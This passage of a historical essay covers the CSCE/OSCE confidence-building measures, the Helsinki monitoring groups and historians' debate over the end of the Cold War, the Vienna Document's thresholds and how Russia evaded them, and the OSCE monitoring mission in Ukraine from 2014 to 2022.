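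The United States made the first inspection that year, near Minsk in Soviet Belorussia. The Soviet government had announced an exercise of 15,000 troops, which was large enough to require notice but 2,000 short of the number at which it had to invite observers. American intelligence noticed that parts of both a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part and suspected the real number was higher. The Soviet authorities agreed to the American request almost at once. Four US Army officers flew in from Frankfurt in an American plane with a Soviet navigator on board. They spent two days covering about 20 square miles in Soviet jeeps and helicopters. They could not enter any command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was the size Moscow had announced.

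The Soviet Union later asked to inspect an exercise in Turkey, and the Turkish government agreed. In August 1988 four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

### Inspection and surprise attack

A few inspections a year could not have stopped an invasion. Three 48-hour visits take up only six days a year, and each covers one area of a very large country. Lundin considers the acceptance of inspection a breakthrough but agrees that there were too few inspections to prevent a surprise attack. He values them mainly because they gave other governments some confidence that a state intended to keep its promises.

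The 1.6 per cent would matter if inspectors chose places and dates at random. In practice, they went where satellites or other intelligence had already shown something odd, as the Americans did at Minsk. The Stockholm Document recognises that states will use such sources to monitor each other. Before 1987, however, a state with such intelligence could not oblige another government to explain itself. If a satellite photographed an unannounced concentration of tanks near Kiev, the Soviet Union had broken no rule and could ignore any questions.

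After 1987, a government preparing an attack had to choose between announcing its troop concentration, which would bring observers from up to 34 states, and hiding it. If another state noticed a hidden concentration and asked to inspect it, the government had 24 hours to agree or refuse, and a refusal would be a warning. Concealment was still possible, but riskier. A government with nothing to hide could settle the matter by admitting four inspectors for two days.

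Inspections help more when an attacker needs longer to prepare. If it takes ten days to assemble the force and a satellite spots it on the third day, inspectors can be there by the fifth. If it takes only three days, they will probably arrive after the fighting has started. An attacker could also use up its quota of inspections by staging suspicious but harmless movements early in the year, although it would still have to give notice of any large concentration. Warnings are useful only if leaders believe them, and Johnson did not in August 1968.

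The penalty for being caught was also mild. Alfonse D'Amato, the New York senator who chaired the Helsinki Commission, asked Barry what would follow a proven violation. Barry supposed that other states would consider some of their own obligations suspended. D'Amato said he didn't believe the agreement could really be enforced. But if inspectors had found a hidden army near the border, NATO's more important response would have been to call up its reserves, and an early warning would have given it more time to do so.

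Inspections like these would have been far too weak to verify cuts in forces, as Reagan said when he welcomed the agreement (Reagan Library, 1986). The team at Minsk only had to find out whether about 15,000 soldiers were on exercise in one place for a few days. To verify a limit on tanks, inspectors would have to count them in every barracks and depot from the Atlantic to the Urals, and then keep checking that nobody had brought in more.

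## Did the process help to end the Cold War?

Communist rule collapsed across most of Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989, less than three years after the Stockholm rules came into force. In November 1990 the CSCE's leaders signed the Charter of Paris, the closest thing the Cold War had to a peace treaty, and at the end of 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. Few historians think the CSCE caused these events by itself, but historians disagree about whether it was one of the main causes or mostly supplied the wording for changes that were coming anyway.

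### The Helsinki effect

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the boldest case for the conference. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), he argues that the human rights norms of the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Norms here are standards of conduct that governments accept as applying to them, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Thomas was answering sceptics who doubted that such norms do much to change how a state treats its own citizens.

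Thomas's argument starts with the Final Act's requirement that each signatory publish the text, which let people in Moscow and Prague read what their governments had promised. Some of them formed groups to compare the promises with what officials did. They could not make their own governments listen, so they sent their reports abroad, and Western diplomats used them at the review meetings. Each arrest then made it harder for a communist government to get the Western trade, credits or arms agreements it wanted. When reformers took power in Moscow, they had a strong reason to stop the arrests, and they could justify the change with a text their own state had signed. Thomas calls the later steps mobilization, backlash and socialization. By socialization he means that communist officials came to treat the standard as one they had to meet.

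Any one of these steps could have failed. The groups might have formed around some other document or been too small to matter, and Soviet leaders might have found the consequences of repression tolerable.

### The Moscow Helsinki Group

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, and founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. The group wrote reports on breaches of the Final Act and passed them to Western diplomats and journalists. That November, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the Soviet leadership that Orlov had asked an American diplomat to see that governments used the group's information, including at the coming review meeting in Belgrade.

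Andropov had decided how to treat such people before the group existed. The National Security Archive (2016), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the report on dissent that he gave the Politburo in December 1975. He counted 860 political prisoners, and 63,108 people to whom the KGB had given "prophylactic treatment", mostly warnings, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents despite the foreign attention Helsinki had brought. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Gorbachev on foreign policy, wrote in his diary that the report was meant to justify this.

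By January 1977 Orlov had helped to start sister groups in Ukraine and Lithuania. On 20 January, Andropov and the chief Soviet prosecutor proposed arrests in a memorandum that the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (2018) reproduces in translation. They expected an outcry in the West and complaints from some foreign communist parties, but wrote "we have no other choice" because the dissidents were setting a dangerous example. They also expected the arrests to have an effect in Czechoslovakia and Poland.

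Their plan was still fairly cautious. They wanted to arrest Alexander Ginzburg, who ran a fund for political prisoners, and Mykola Rudenko, who led the Ukrainian group, but to investigate Rudenko in Donetsk instead of Kiev. Tomas Venclova, a Lithuanian member, could take the trip to the United States he had requested. Orlov would face a lesser charge and stay free during the investigation, unless he forced them to arrest him. The KGB arrested him three weeks later anyway.

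Soviet officials may have timed the trials so that none took place during the main Belgrade meeting, while 34 other delegations were in session. A court in the Donetsk region convicted Rudenko in the summer of 1977, before the meeting opened. On 1 April 1978, a few weeks after it closed, Andropov and the prosecutor recommended trying Orlov and Ginzburg. If the timing was deliberate, the risk of embarrassment at the meeting influenced when the trials were held but did not prevent them.

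The court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Other members went to prison or emigrated, and the last few still free dissolved the group in September 1982. Three years later the CIA concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with Thomas's account, because the consequences of repression evidently did not deter Brezhnev or Andropov.

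Orlov's release is ambiguous evidence too. Gorbachev's government sent him to the United States in October 1986, as part of settling a spy scandal before the Reykjavik summit with Reagan. The superpowers struck that bargain, but Orlov would hardly have been worth including if the group's reports had not made him famous. In 1990 the Russian republic's supreme court annulled his conviction, finding that he had criticised officials for breaking international human rights agreements and that this was not a crime. The group had maintained this in 1976, but the judges accepted it only after Gorbachev had changed the political climate.

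### Charter 77

The opposition in Czechoslovakia survived but stayed small. Its founders secretly drafted a declaration in late 1976 and collected the first 240 signatures on handwritten cards. According to the National Security Archive's *Charter 77 After 30 Years* (2007), the secret police arrested them for subversion on 6 January 1977, before they could deliver the declaration to parliament. Western newspapers published it the next day.

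The signatories of Charter 77 formed what they called a "loose, informal and open association" (English version in the Center for History and New Media's *Manifesto of Charter 77*) rather than a political party, and asked the government to obey rules it had already accepted.

Most of those rules came from two United Nations covenants on human rights rather than from Helsinki. The declaration, as it appears in RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77*, opens with these covenants, which Czechoslovakia had signed in 1968 and printed in its official collection of laws in October 1976. The signatories mention the Final Act because it had confirmed the covenants. A sceptic can fairly argue that the covenants alone would have been enough, since they were binding treaties and the Final Act was not.

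On the other hand, the Czechoslovak parliament ratified the covenants only in November 1975, seven years after the country signed them and three months after the Helsinki summit. The summit may well have prompted the ratification. Dissidents also linked the covenants to the Helsinki agreement early. The journal article *Socialism and Human Rights* notes that on 8 November 1975 three prominent Czech dissenters appealed to the government to carry out both.

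Western officials took up the Charter's reports much as Thomas describes, and the US Helsinki Commission published five years of the Charter's documents in English in *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia*. About 1,900 people in Czechoslovakia had signed the Charter by 17 November 1989, when the protests that ended communist rule began, according to Blazek (2007). That is roughly one citizen in 8,000. People who signed could lose their jobs or their children's university places, so the figure understates sympathy for the Charter by an unknown amount. The Charter's influence in 1989 came largely through a few individuals, including Václav Havel, one of its first spokesmen, who was president by the end of December.

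### The thirty-sixth player

In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, the historian Sarah Snyder puts more weight on the connections between activists than on the text of the Final Act. She argues that a transnational network made human rights a central subject of East-West diplomacy and pressed governments on both sides to change their policies. Its main Western member was Helsinki Watch, a private American group, which helped to set up the International Helsinki Federation in 1982, the year the Moscow group dissolved. Soviet police could not close the offices in New York and Vienna, which went on publicising the cases of the Moscow group's members.

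Bloed (2023), who helped to found the Dutch Helsinki committee in the 1980s, reports that people came to see the activists as the "36th player" beside the 35 states. Western governments relied on them for information about abuses that their own agencies did not have. But private organisations never gained direct access to the negotiations, according to Andrei Zagorski's work, which Pap (2025) summarises in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*. Activists therefore needed a government to raise their cases there.

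At the third review meeting, which opened in Vienna in November 1986, Shevardnadze astonished the other delegations by proposing that the CSCE hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Snyder thinks Helsinki Watch and the US Helsinki Commission influenced the proposal, directly or indirectly. Bloed objects that Soviet officials invited both bodies to Moscow to win Western support for an idea they already had. The activists disagreed about whether the proposal was a trick. Bloed's doubt seems reasonable, because an invitation issued after the proposal is poor evidence that the two bodies prompted it. He still accepts Snyder's broader argument that the network influenced events, as one factor among several.

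The conference did open in Moscow, on 10 September 1991. The National Security Archive (2016) calls it a bittersweet achievement for Gorbachev, who had long wanted it. By then he had survived an attempted coup, and the Soviet Union would dissolve less than four months later.

### The legitimacy Brezhnev wanted

Neither Thomas nor Snyder explains very well why Soviet leaders stayed in a process that exposed them to so much criticism. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018), a history of the negotiations based on archives in eight countries, offers an answer. Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020) reprints a scholarly roundtable on the book's argument and the objections to it, along with Morgan's reply.

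Morgan thinks governments on both sides faced a crisis of legitimacy by the late 1960s, meaning their citizens and allies no longer took their right to rule or lead for granted. Brezhnev tried to rebuild Soviet legitimacy by presenting the Communist Party as the guarantor of peace, and the conference was central to that effort. "If Helsinki is held, then I can die," he said. He reasoned that state sovereignty would protect him from awkward promises and that he could carry out only the parts of the agreement he liked.

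The Soviet government had advertised the Final Act as a triumph, so it could not easily disown the agreement. It copied the ten principles into the Soviet constitution of 1977. It stayed in the process despite the criticism it faced at the Belgrade and Madrid meetings, when leaving would have been simple and seemingly attractive. Some officials had other hopes for the agreement, including Kovalev, the Soviet negotiator, who wanted it to help reform the Soviet system from within.

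This fixes the weakest step in Thomas's argument. Even if repression did Brezhnev little harm in the short run, the Final Act stayed in force, and a later leader could use it, as Gorbachev did. He told the Politburo that the provisions on information obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio, and he overruled the chief of the General Staff on the military confidence-building measures. When the experts' meeting on human contacts in Bern failed, he eased travel restrictions without an agreement.

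Gottfried Niedhart, a German historian at the roundtable, thinks Morgan overstates the Western victory and finds his tone triumphalist. Niedhart also doubts that the Final Act shaped the thinking of every communist leader, citing Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and Erich Honecker of East Germany as likely exceptions.

### Money, Gorbachev and collapse from within

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the end of the Cold War mainly by Soviet material decline. In a 2000 article in *International Security*, they argued that Soviet growth had been slowing for years while the country carried a very heavy military budget, subsidised its allies and was cut off from the multinational production that was making Western firms more efficient. They saw retreat as the sensible response, and argued that many Soviet officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas accepted that the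 old course cost too much. On this view, human rights language accompanied the retreat but did not cause it. Niedhart similarly says that the talks between Kohl and Gorbachev on German unification became largely a matter of cash.

Economic decline explains the pressure on Soviet leaders better than it explains their response. A poor state can cut its subsidies and still shoot demonstrators, and Soviet leaders had the troops in place to do so in 1989. Gorbachev's own choices help explain why they did not. Vladislav Zubok, who introduced the roundtable and grew up in the Soviet Union, calls Gorbachev's leadership the strangest accident in Soviet history. According to the Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance*, Mark Kramer, a historian at Harvard, likewise traces the fall of the Warsaw Pact to a radical change of Soviet policy in 1989, after which Moscow no longer put down dissent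 in Eastern Europe.

In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin argues that outside Poland, Eastern Europe had hardly any organised opposition in 1989, and that the ruling establishments brought down their own system. They had borrowed from Western banks to buy modern machinery, failed to make goods the West would buy, and borrowed again to repay the loans. When Moscow stopped supporting them, they had no money and little belief in the system. If Kotkin is right, historians who credit dissidents with the collapse overstate their role.

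The debts may matter to Thomas's argument as well. Douglas Selvage studied the files of the KGB and the Stasi, the East German secret police. According to Pap, he found that the police had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc by 1980–82 but failed to destroy the network abroad, because their governments still needed Western money and arms agreements. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage". Economic weakness made communist governments open to Western pressure, and the Final Act influenced what Western governments asked for in return. Brooks and Wohlforth could accept nearly all of this and still hold that economic weakness was the main cause.

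### Would 1989 have come without the Final Act?

Morgan says Gorbachev might well have followed the same policies without the conference. But he argues that the Final Act reinforced Gorbachev's convictions, helped him argue with hardliners, and affected the speed and manner in which Soviet control unravelled. Morgan also describes the Final Act as the foundation of the peace settlement that followed. That claim is easier to document because the Charter of Paris drew directly on the 1975 text.

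KGB reports to the Politburo show that Soviet leaders knew about the monitoring groups, worried about the Belgrade meeting and weighed foreign reactions before making arrests. Chernyaev's diary and notes of Politburo meetings show Gorbachev citing the Final Act to his colleagues, but he may have made up his mind for other reasons. The KGB reports may exaggerate, because the agency wanted wider powers and had an interest in describing a handful of scientists as a Western plot. Many of the reports now available are copies in the papers of Dmitri Volkogonov, a Soviet general and historian, while most of the KGB's archive in Moscow remains closed.

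Activists' testimony has the opposite bias. Snyder's last chapter takes its title from a tribute, "Perhaps without you, our revolution would not be". People who win a revolution tend to give their friends abroad generous credit, and their thanks are better evidence of what sustained the dissidents than of why the police did not shoot.

Comparisons with communist states outside the conference help a little. Zubok brings up China, whose leaders never accepted principles like Helsinki's and kept power in 1989 by using the army. But China differed from Eastern Europe in many other ways, and it had no foreign protector whose withdrawal could bring the regime down. Albania is a closer comparison. It refused to join the CSCE, partly because its rulers thought stability at home required isolation, as Mëhill Kaba concludes from newly opened Albanian files. They gave up their monopoly on power in December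 1990, while Albania was still outside the CSCE. So a communist regime in Europe could fall without signing the Final Act, though this one fell a year after its neighbours and probably because they had fallen.

### Military measures or human rights

Most of this literature treats Basket III and Principle VII as the parts that mattered. Oliver Bange, a German historian, thinks scholars have neglected the military side. He argues that Soviet leaders under Gorbachev traded human rights concessions for military security in the negotiations on confidence-building measures. Stasi officers also saw this as a trade, a "sell-out" that protected their country against NATO but left the ruling party exposed to its citizens.

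The order of events only partly fits Bange's account, because the first military concession came before the rights concessions it was supposed to reward. Moscow accepted on-site inspection in August 1986, before it released Orlov and before Shevardnadze made his proposal in Vienna. The exchange looks clearer by the end of the Vienna meeting in January 1989, when the closing round produced both stronger human rights commitments and a mandate for the talks on cutting conventional forces that Gorbachev badly wanted. Bange's East German sources are strong evidence of what the Stasi feared, but only second-hand evidence of why Gorbachev agreed.

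The most important military fact of 1989 was that Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and it does not clearly support either side of this argument. The Final Act's ban on force, which the Stockholm Document repeated for states in the same alliance, was a security provision, and it protected demonstrators in Leipzig and Prague more than any clause on visas did. But Gorbachev could have ignored it, as Brezhnev ignored the UN Charter in 1968. The inspections played no visible part in events that autumn, though by then they had given both alliances some practice in trusting each other's accounts of where their armies were.

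### Why the effects differed

The Final Act affected opposition differently from country to country. In Poland, the opposition of 1980–81 was a trade union with about ten million members, which owed far more to prices, wages and the Catholic Church than to Helsinki. Jacek Czaputowicz, a former Polish activist, sees a narrower role for the Final Act, which he says gave the opposition legitimacy and helped it co-operate with Western peace movements. East Germans tended to use the Final Act to leave. Honecker's government approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate in 1984, and Morgan thinks it felt bound, at least in part, by what it had signed, but West Germany was also lending it large sums at the time.

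Hungary stood to gain a lot from trade with the West and had little to fear from Western criticism. Neutral Austria had spent years easing travel across their common border, and Maximilian Graf credits this policy with speeding up the changes of 1989, when East Germans fled west through Hungary. Ceaușescu, by contrast, spent the 1980s paying off Romania's foreign debt, which caused Romanians severe hardship. His government then had little reason to care what Western creditors thought, and it fell in December 1989 only after its forces had fired on crowds.

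These cases are too few for a proper test, but a country's dependence on the West seems to predict the effect of the Final Act better than its number of dissidents does. All of these regimes fell, however much they depended on the West. The archives of the former satellite states are far more open than Moscow's, so historians can follow quite closely what the Stasi or the Czechoslovak police reported and what ministers decided. The files are much less useful for explaining why several hundred thousand people, most of whom had never signed a dissident statement, joined a march in November 1989.

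### Common security or rivalry by other means?

Morgan writes that the West turned the Soviet proposal "into a tool for waging cold war by other means". The French record supports this, showing that diplomats thought cultural co-operation might slowly corrode Eastern societies. Soviet officials rightly suspected this motive from the start. Yet Gorbachev took the idea of common security seriously and believed that accepting Western standards on rights would make his country safer by making it less frightening.

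The two descriptions may fit different parts of the same agreement. Rules on exercises and inspections made both sides safer in the sense that Palme meant. The human rights provisions instead made citizens safer from their governments, several of which depended on their citizens being afraid.

Palme's argument was about states that could destroy each other, and by that standard the process worked, since no army crossed the line through Germany. But the Soviet Union ceased to exist without being attacked, and Brezhnev would surely not have called that security. Zubok observes that China's leaders resist the principles of 1975 even more firmly today than they did then. Can a forum offer common security to a government that expects other members to use the forum to weaken its hold on its own people, as the West used Helsinki?

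## The Vienna Document and the monitoring mission in Ukraine, 2014-2022

NATO badly wanted a yearly exchange of information on where each army kept its troops, but failed to get one at Stockholm in 1986. In November 1990 the CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document, which added this exchange to the Stockholm rules, along with a procedure for demanding an explanation when another army did something unexpected. They issued new editions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The hardest test of the rules began in Ukraine in 2014.

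### What the Vienna Documents added

By 15 December each year, every state gives the others a list of its land and air units, with their peacetime locations, manpower and major weapons. Other states can check the list through evaluation visits, by sending a small team to one barracks to compare what it finds with the entry. A state must accept one visit a year for every sixty units it has listed, up to fifteen visits. Governments use Stockholm-style inspections to look for an undeclared exercise in a particular area, whereas from an evaluation visit they learn how many tanks a regiment normally has, which helps when a satellite later photographs that regiment near a border.

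States also have to report reinforcements planned to last more than 21 days if the number of added troops exceeds a threshold. In the 1992 Vienna Document (online at the Federation of American Scientists), the thresholds were 1,500 troops for a combat unit and 5,000 for a formation, meaning several units under one headquarters. In the 2011 edition, they are 1,000 and 3,000.

The main figures and deadlines in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011) are these:

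| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data on forces | Every year, by 15 December |
| Calendar of exercises | By 15 November for the following year |
| Notice | 42 days ahead, from 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Observers | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces; from 3,500 troops for landings and parachute drops |
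| Very large exercises | No more than one above 40,000 troops in three years |
| Inspections | Up to three a year in each state |
| Evaluation visits | One to fifteen a year in each state |
| Unusual military activity | A written explanation within 48 hours of a request |

The Vienna Document's cap on the number of very large exercises was new, since the Stockholm rules had only required longer notice of them. The zone covered by the rules now included Central Asia as well as Europe up to the Urals. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), the rules still did not cover fleets and air forces exercising on their own.

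### Ways round the thresholds

The Vienna Document kept the Stockholm rule that exempts alert exercises, also known as snap exercises, from advance notice. The exemption makes sense because an army cannot test how quickly its soldiers react if it tells 56 other governments six weeks ahead, but an attacker also wants to avoid giving notice.

On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap check of combat readiness involving 150,000 troops, according to the Russian defence ministry. Early the next morning, armed men without insignia took over the parliament building in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed three weeks later. Richter, in his article for the OSCE, reads the Stockholm limits on very large exercises as ruling out exercises of that size unless a state has announced them long in advance. Russia plainly read them differently. In *The Future of the Vienna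 Document*, published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, Shakirov (2019) maintains that the snap checks met Russia's formal commitments. He acknowledges that Western officials thought that holding so many broke the spirit of the document, if not the letter, and suggests that Russia could hold them more openly.

A state can also keep its declared numbers low by dividing its troops among several exercises, because the thresholds apply to troops taking part in one activity under a single operational command. If a general staff runs four exercises of 12,000 troops in the same week under four commanders, it has 48,000 troops in the field but does not have to invite observers. If each exercise has 8,900 troops, it does not have to give notice either.

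Western governments suspected something like this in September 2017, when Russia and Belarus held Zapad 2017, a week of manoeuvres near the borders of Poland and the Baltic states. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required them to admit observers from every participating State. Ursula von der Leyen, the German defence minister, had predicted more than 100,000. Later Western estimates were much lower than hers but still several times the declared figure, because they included naval, airborne and other exercises that Russia held in the same weeks but counted separately. In October, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, complained that the exercise had involved more troops and a larger area than Russia had told the alliance to expect.

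Belarus voluntarily invited some foreign observers, but such guests have no right to choose what they see. Some governments also feared that the Russian troops would stay in Belarus afterwards, but the troops went home. Moscow's low figure therefore alarmed its neighbours about a threat that did not materialise. Unless Moscow wanted them alarmed, it would have lost little by allowing a full observation programme.

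Four years later the Russian defence ministry publicly described the next Zapad exercise as involving up to 200,000 personnel, but told other governments that the parts subject to the Vienna Document fell below the observation threshold. According to Shakirov, NATO officials argued that Russia had not held an exercise above that threshold since 1991. He proposes that Russia hold one with full observation as a goodwill gesture, which he thinks would require no change to the document.

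The inspection quotas were too small to make up for these gaps. Russia still had to accept only three inspections a year, as under the Stockholm rules, and 56 other states now shared them. From 2020 many states stopped hosting inspections, citing the pandemic, so the measure best suited to checking a build-up was largely out of use when Russia began to mass troops in 2021. The yearly data exchange continued even after the full-scale invasion.

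### The demand for an explanation

Under Chapter III of the document, a state worried about another's "unusual and unscheduled" military activity away from its normal bases can ask for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can request a meeting with the other, to be held within a further 48 hours and open to other interested states. Either side can then call a meeting of all participating States, again within 48 hours. The OSCE's two standing bodies in Vienna sit together at this meeting and may recommend ways to calm the situation. A state can bring a suspicious troop movement before all 57 governments in about a week. The document contains no penalty for refusing to answer or to attend.

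In the first months of the 2014 crisis, states sent requests for explanations to both Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine also invited foreign officers to observe, using a provision for voluntary visits that no state had used before. *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Neukirch 2015), an account by an OSCE official, reports that 30 states sent 56 unarmed military and civilian personnel between 5 and 20 March. The visitors tried several times to enter Crimea, but unidentified armed men turned them back.

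The American mission to the OSCE later said that Russia had failed to give details of its activity on the Ukrainian border and had refused to attend the meetings called to discuss it (*Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*, Kyiv Post, 2022). By the end of October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine, which had asked for them, and 11 states had taken part in five visits to Russia. On 25 April an armed group in the eastern city of Sloviansk seized a team of the visiting inspectors and held them until 3 May.

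On 7 April 2021, Ukraine invoked Chapter III over what its ambassador, Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk (2021), called an unprecedented concentration of 110,000 Russian troops along the border and in Crimea. It asked Russia for the location, dates and purpose of the activity and details of the forces involved. Russia replied that it was not conducting any such activities, according to *Ukraine initiates new OSCE meeting over Russian troops at border*, a report by the Ukrainian state news agency, Ukrinform.

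Sweden, which held the OSCE chair, convened a meeting on Saturday 10 April. Thirty-nine of the 57 states attended, but Russia did not. Russia also stayed away on 14 April, when the two standing bodies met jointly under Swedish and Armenian chairs and participants recommended steps to reduce the tension. Courtney Austrian (2021), the American chargé d'affaires, regretted Russia's absence and noted that Moscow had still not supplied the information. Russian diplomats did attend the regular meetings of the Permanent Council, the weekly gathering of ambassadors, where they said their country's actions needed no further explanation.

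On 22 April the Russian defence minister announced that the troops would return to their bases. He might have done so without any meeting in Vienna, since President Joe Biden had called Putin on 13 April and offered him a summit. Much of the equipment stayed near the border.

Several states tried to use the procedure again in December 2021, and Ukraine made a new request on 11 February 2022. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine requests meeting with Russia, Vienna Document participating states* reported that two days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had failed to respond and asked for a meeting within 48 hours. According to a Russian account on the website Embassy Life, Moscow did answer. In that account, Russian diplomats accused Ukrainian forces of shelling civilians in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed separatists had been fighting since 2014, and called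 the request an attempt to distract attention. Kuleba and the Russian diplomats may have been describing the same reply, which contained nothing about where the Russian troops were going or when they would leave.

Russia did not attend the meeting that the Polish chair mediated on 15 February or the joint meeting on the 18th. At the joint meeting, the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, said that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine. Tens of thousands of Russian troops were then in Belarus for a joint exercise due to end on 20 February, but on that day the Belarusian defence minister said it would continue. Russia invaded on the 24th, partly from Belarus.

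These refusals seem to have given little warning of an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent before anyone asks for an explanation, and that Russia would certainly refuse to explain if it meant to attack. If Russia would also refuse 80 per cent of the time when it only meant to frighten Ukraine, a refusal raises the estimate to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8), or about 29 per cent. If it would refuse only 10 per cent of the time when it had no plan to attack, a refusal raises the estimate to about 77 per cent. The record is closer to the first case, because Russia refused to explain itself in 2021 and then announced a withdrawal, and refused in much the same way in 2022 before invading.

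Confidence-building measures rest on the assumption that a state with peaceful intentions wants others to know it. But a state that uses troops to extract concessions has a reason not to explain them even if it never plans to fight, since an honest explanation would reassure the neighbour it is trying to scare. In February 2022, the warning of an invasion came mainly from American intelligence. The Vienna meetings gave the United States a formal occasion to present its figures on Russian troops, and every government present could see that Russia offered no account of its own. Several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade.

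Johan Engvall, an analyst whom Shakirov quotes, calls the Vienna Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis because it rests on trust. That seems right for 2014 and 2022, though it somewhat undervalues the yearly data exchange, which did not depend on Russian goodwill during a crisis.

### A mission to Ukraine, without Crimea

The OSCE's main response in 2014 was the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, which the Permanent Council set up on 21 March, three days after Putin signed the treaty annexing Crimea. Its mandate provided for 100 unarmed civilian monitors and up to 400 more (OSCE, 2014). They were to report on security, establish the facts of particular incidents, monitor human rights and encourage local dialogue.

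Russia agreed to the mission after resisting for three weeks. The monitors were to work "throughout the country", but none of the starting cities listed in the decision was in Crimea. Naharnet's *OSCE to Send Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* that day quoted Andrei Kelin, the Russian ambassador, as saying this was in line with "geopolitical realities". Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia each attached its own interpretation of the text. The governments could agree on the mission because they left open which country Crimea belonged to, and the monitors never worked there.

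The OSCE had an advance team at work in Kyiv the next morning and 100 monitors in place by 22 April, although it had no approved budget for the year. It borrowed 32 staff from its headquarters and nine other missions, and bought every flak jacket in stock in Austria. In the haste, recruiters chose monitors from their CVs alone and gave them only two days of training.

The mission's first-year budget was 57.18 million euros, when the rest of the OSCE's work cost 142 million. UNIAN's *Mandate of OSCE SMM to Ukraine extended by one year* (2017) gives a budget of 105.5 million for the year from April 2017, nearly twice that of the first year. At one point the mission had 781 staff, including 489 monitors, two-thirds of them in the east, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Number of OSCE SMM monitors in Ukraine increases to 489*. In February 2017 the OSCE's secretary general, Lamberto Zannier, announced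 a plan for 800 monitors, The Moscow Times (2017) reported.

The mandate ran for six months at first and later for a year at a time, and each renewal required a Ukrainian request and consensus among the 57 states. In 2021 the states approved the extension on the day the old mandate expired, as Ukrinform's *Mandate of OSCE SMM to eastern Ukraine extended by one year* (2021) noted.

### Patrols, drones and cameras

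In September 2014, after Ukrainian forces suffered heavy losses in the Donbas, negotiators meeting in Minsk agreed on a ceasefire. They asked the mission to watch the front line, check that both sides had withdrawn guns with a calibre above 100 mm, and monitor the departure of foreign fighters. Governments usually give these jobs to soldiers. Neukirch notes that, for this work, a civilian mission lacked a force to protect it, mine clearance, the means to rescue monitors from crossfire, and radar that traces shells back to the gun. The OSCE kept the mission civilian anyway, partly because key delegations insisted and partly because the people in charge thought armed monitors would lose access to the east.

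The mission tried to compensate with equipment. Its first drone flew near Mariupol on 23 October 2014, four months after the idea appeared in an internal paper. It later added long-range drones and fixed cameras at some of the worst parts of the front line, including Avdiivka and Shyrokyne. The cameras were most useful after dark, when patrols were back at their bases and much of the firing took place.

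Both sides restricted the monitors' movements, but most of the obstruction came in areas that the separatists held. Gunmen turned patrols back and jammed or shot at drones. In May 2014 armed groups abducted two teams of four monitors and held them until late June, and the mission suspended its work in separatist territory. On 23 April 2017 a mission vehicle hit a mine in the Luhansk region, killing Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and the mission afterwards kept its patrols to paved roads. Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, told a meeting in Kyiv that sending more observers would be pointless without free access to the whole territory, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

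The largest gap in monitoring was the border. Ukraine had lost control of about 400 kilometres of its frontier with Russia, through which men and weapons could reach the separatists. In July 2014 the states agreed to send a separate team of 16 observers, but only to two checkpoints on the Russian side. The main mission could sometimes see more with its drones. In October 2018 it lost a long-range drone close to the border, on a flight that had spotted a convoy of trucks and an anti-aircraft missile system. The checkpoint mission closed in September 2021 after Russia declined to renew it.

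### Whether the monitors restrained the fighting

The mission recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, 300,000 in 2019, 135,000 in 2020 and 94,000 in 2021. These totals are only a rough measure of the fighting. Monitors and cameras logged each explosion, burst of fire or projectile in flight, so one night's exchange could produce hundreds of entries, and a new camera could raise the total without any more shooting. The totals also left out anything the monitors and cameras did not see or hear.

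Even so, the fall after 2019 is too large to be an effect of the counting, and the mission probably did not cause it. Much the same monitors were on the same front line in 2019 and 2021. The difference was a ceasefire that the parties negotiated, which took effect on 27 July 2020 and which their commanders enforced for a time. The mission's presence had not produced that result in the previous five years.

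The mission probably did some good on a smaller scale. Monitors arranged local ceasefires so engineers could repair water pipes and power lines, and they talked to commanders on both sides who had few other ways of reaching each other. They may also have discouraged some shelling near where they patrolled, although gunners could wait until they left. None of this affected Moscow's decision to invade in 2022. The monitors were there to watch a front line in the Donbas, and the invasion also came from Belarus, Russia and Crimea.

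### The record, and what it cost

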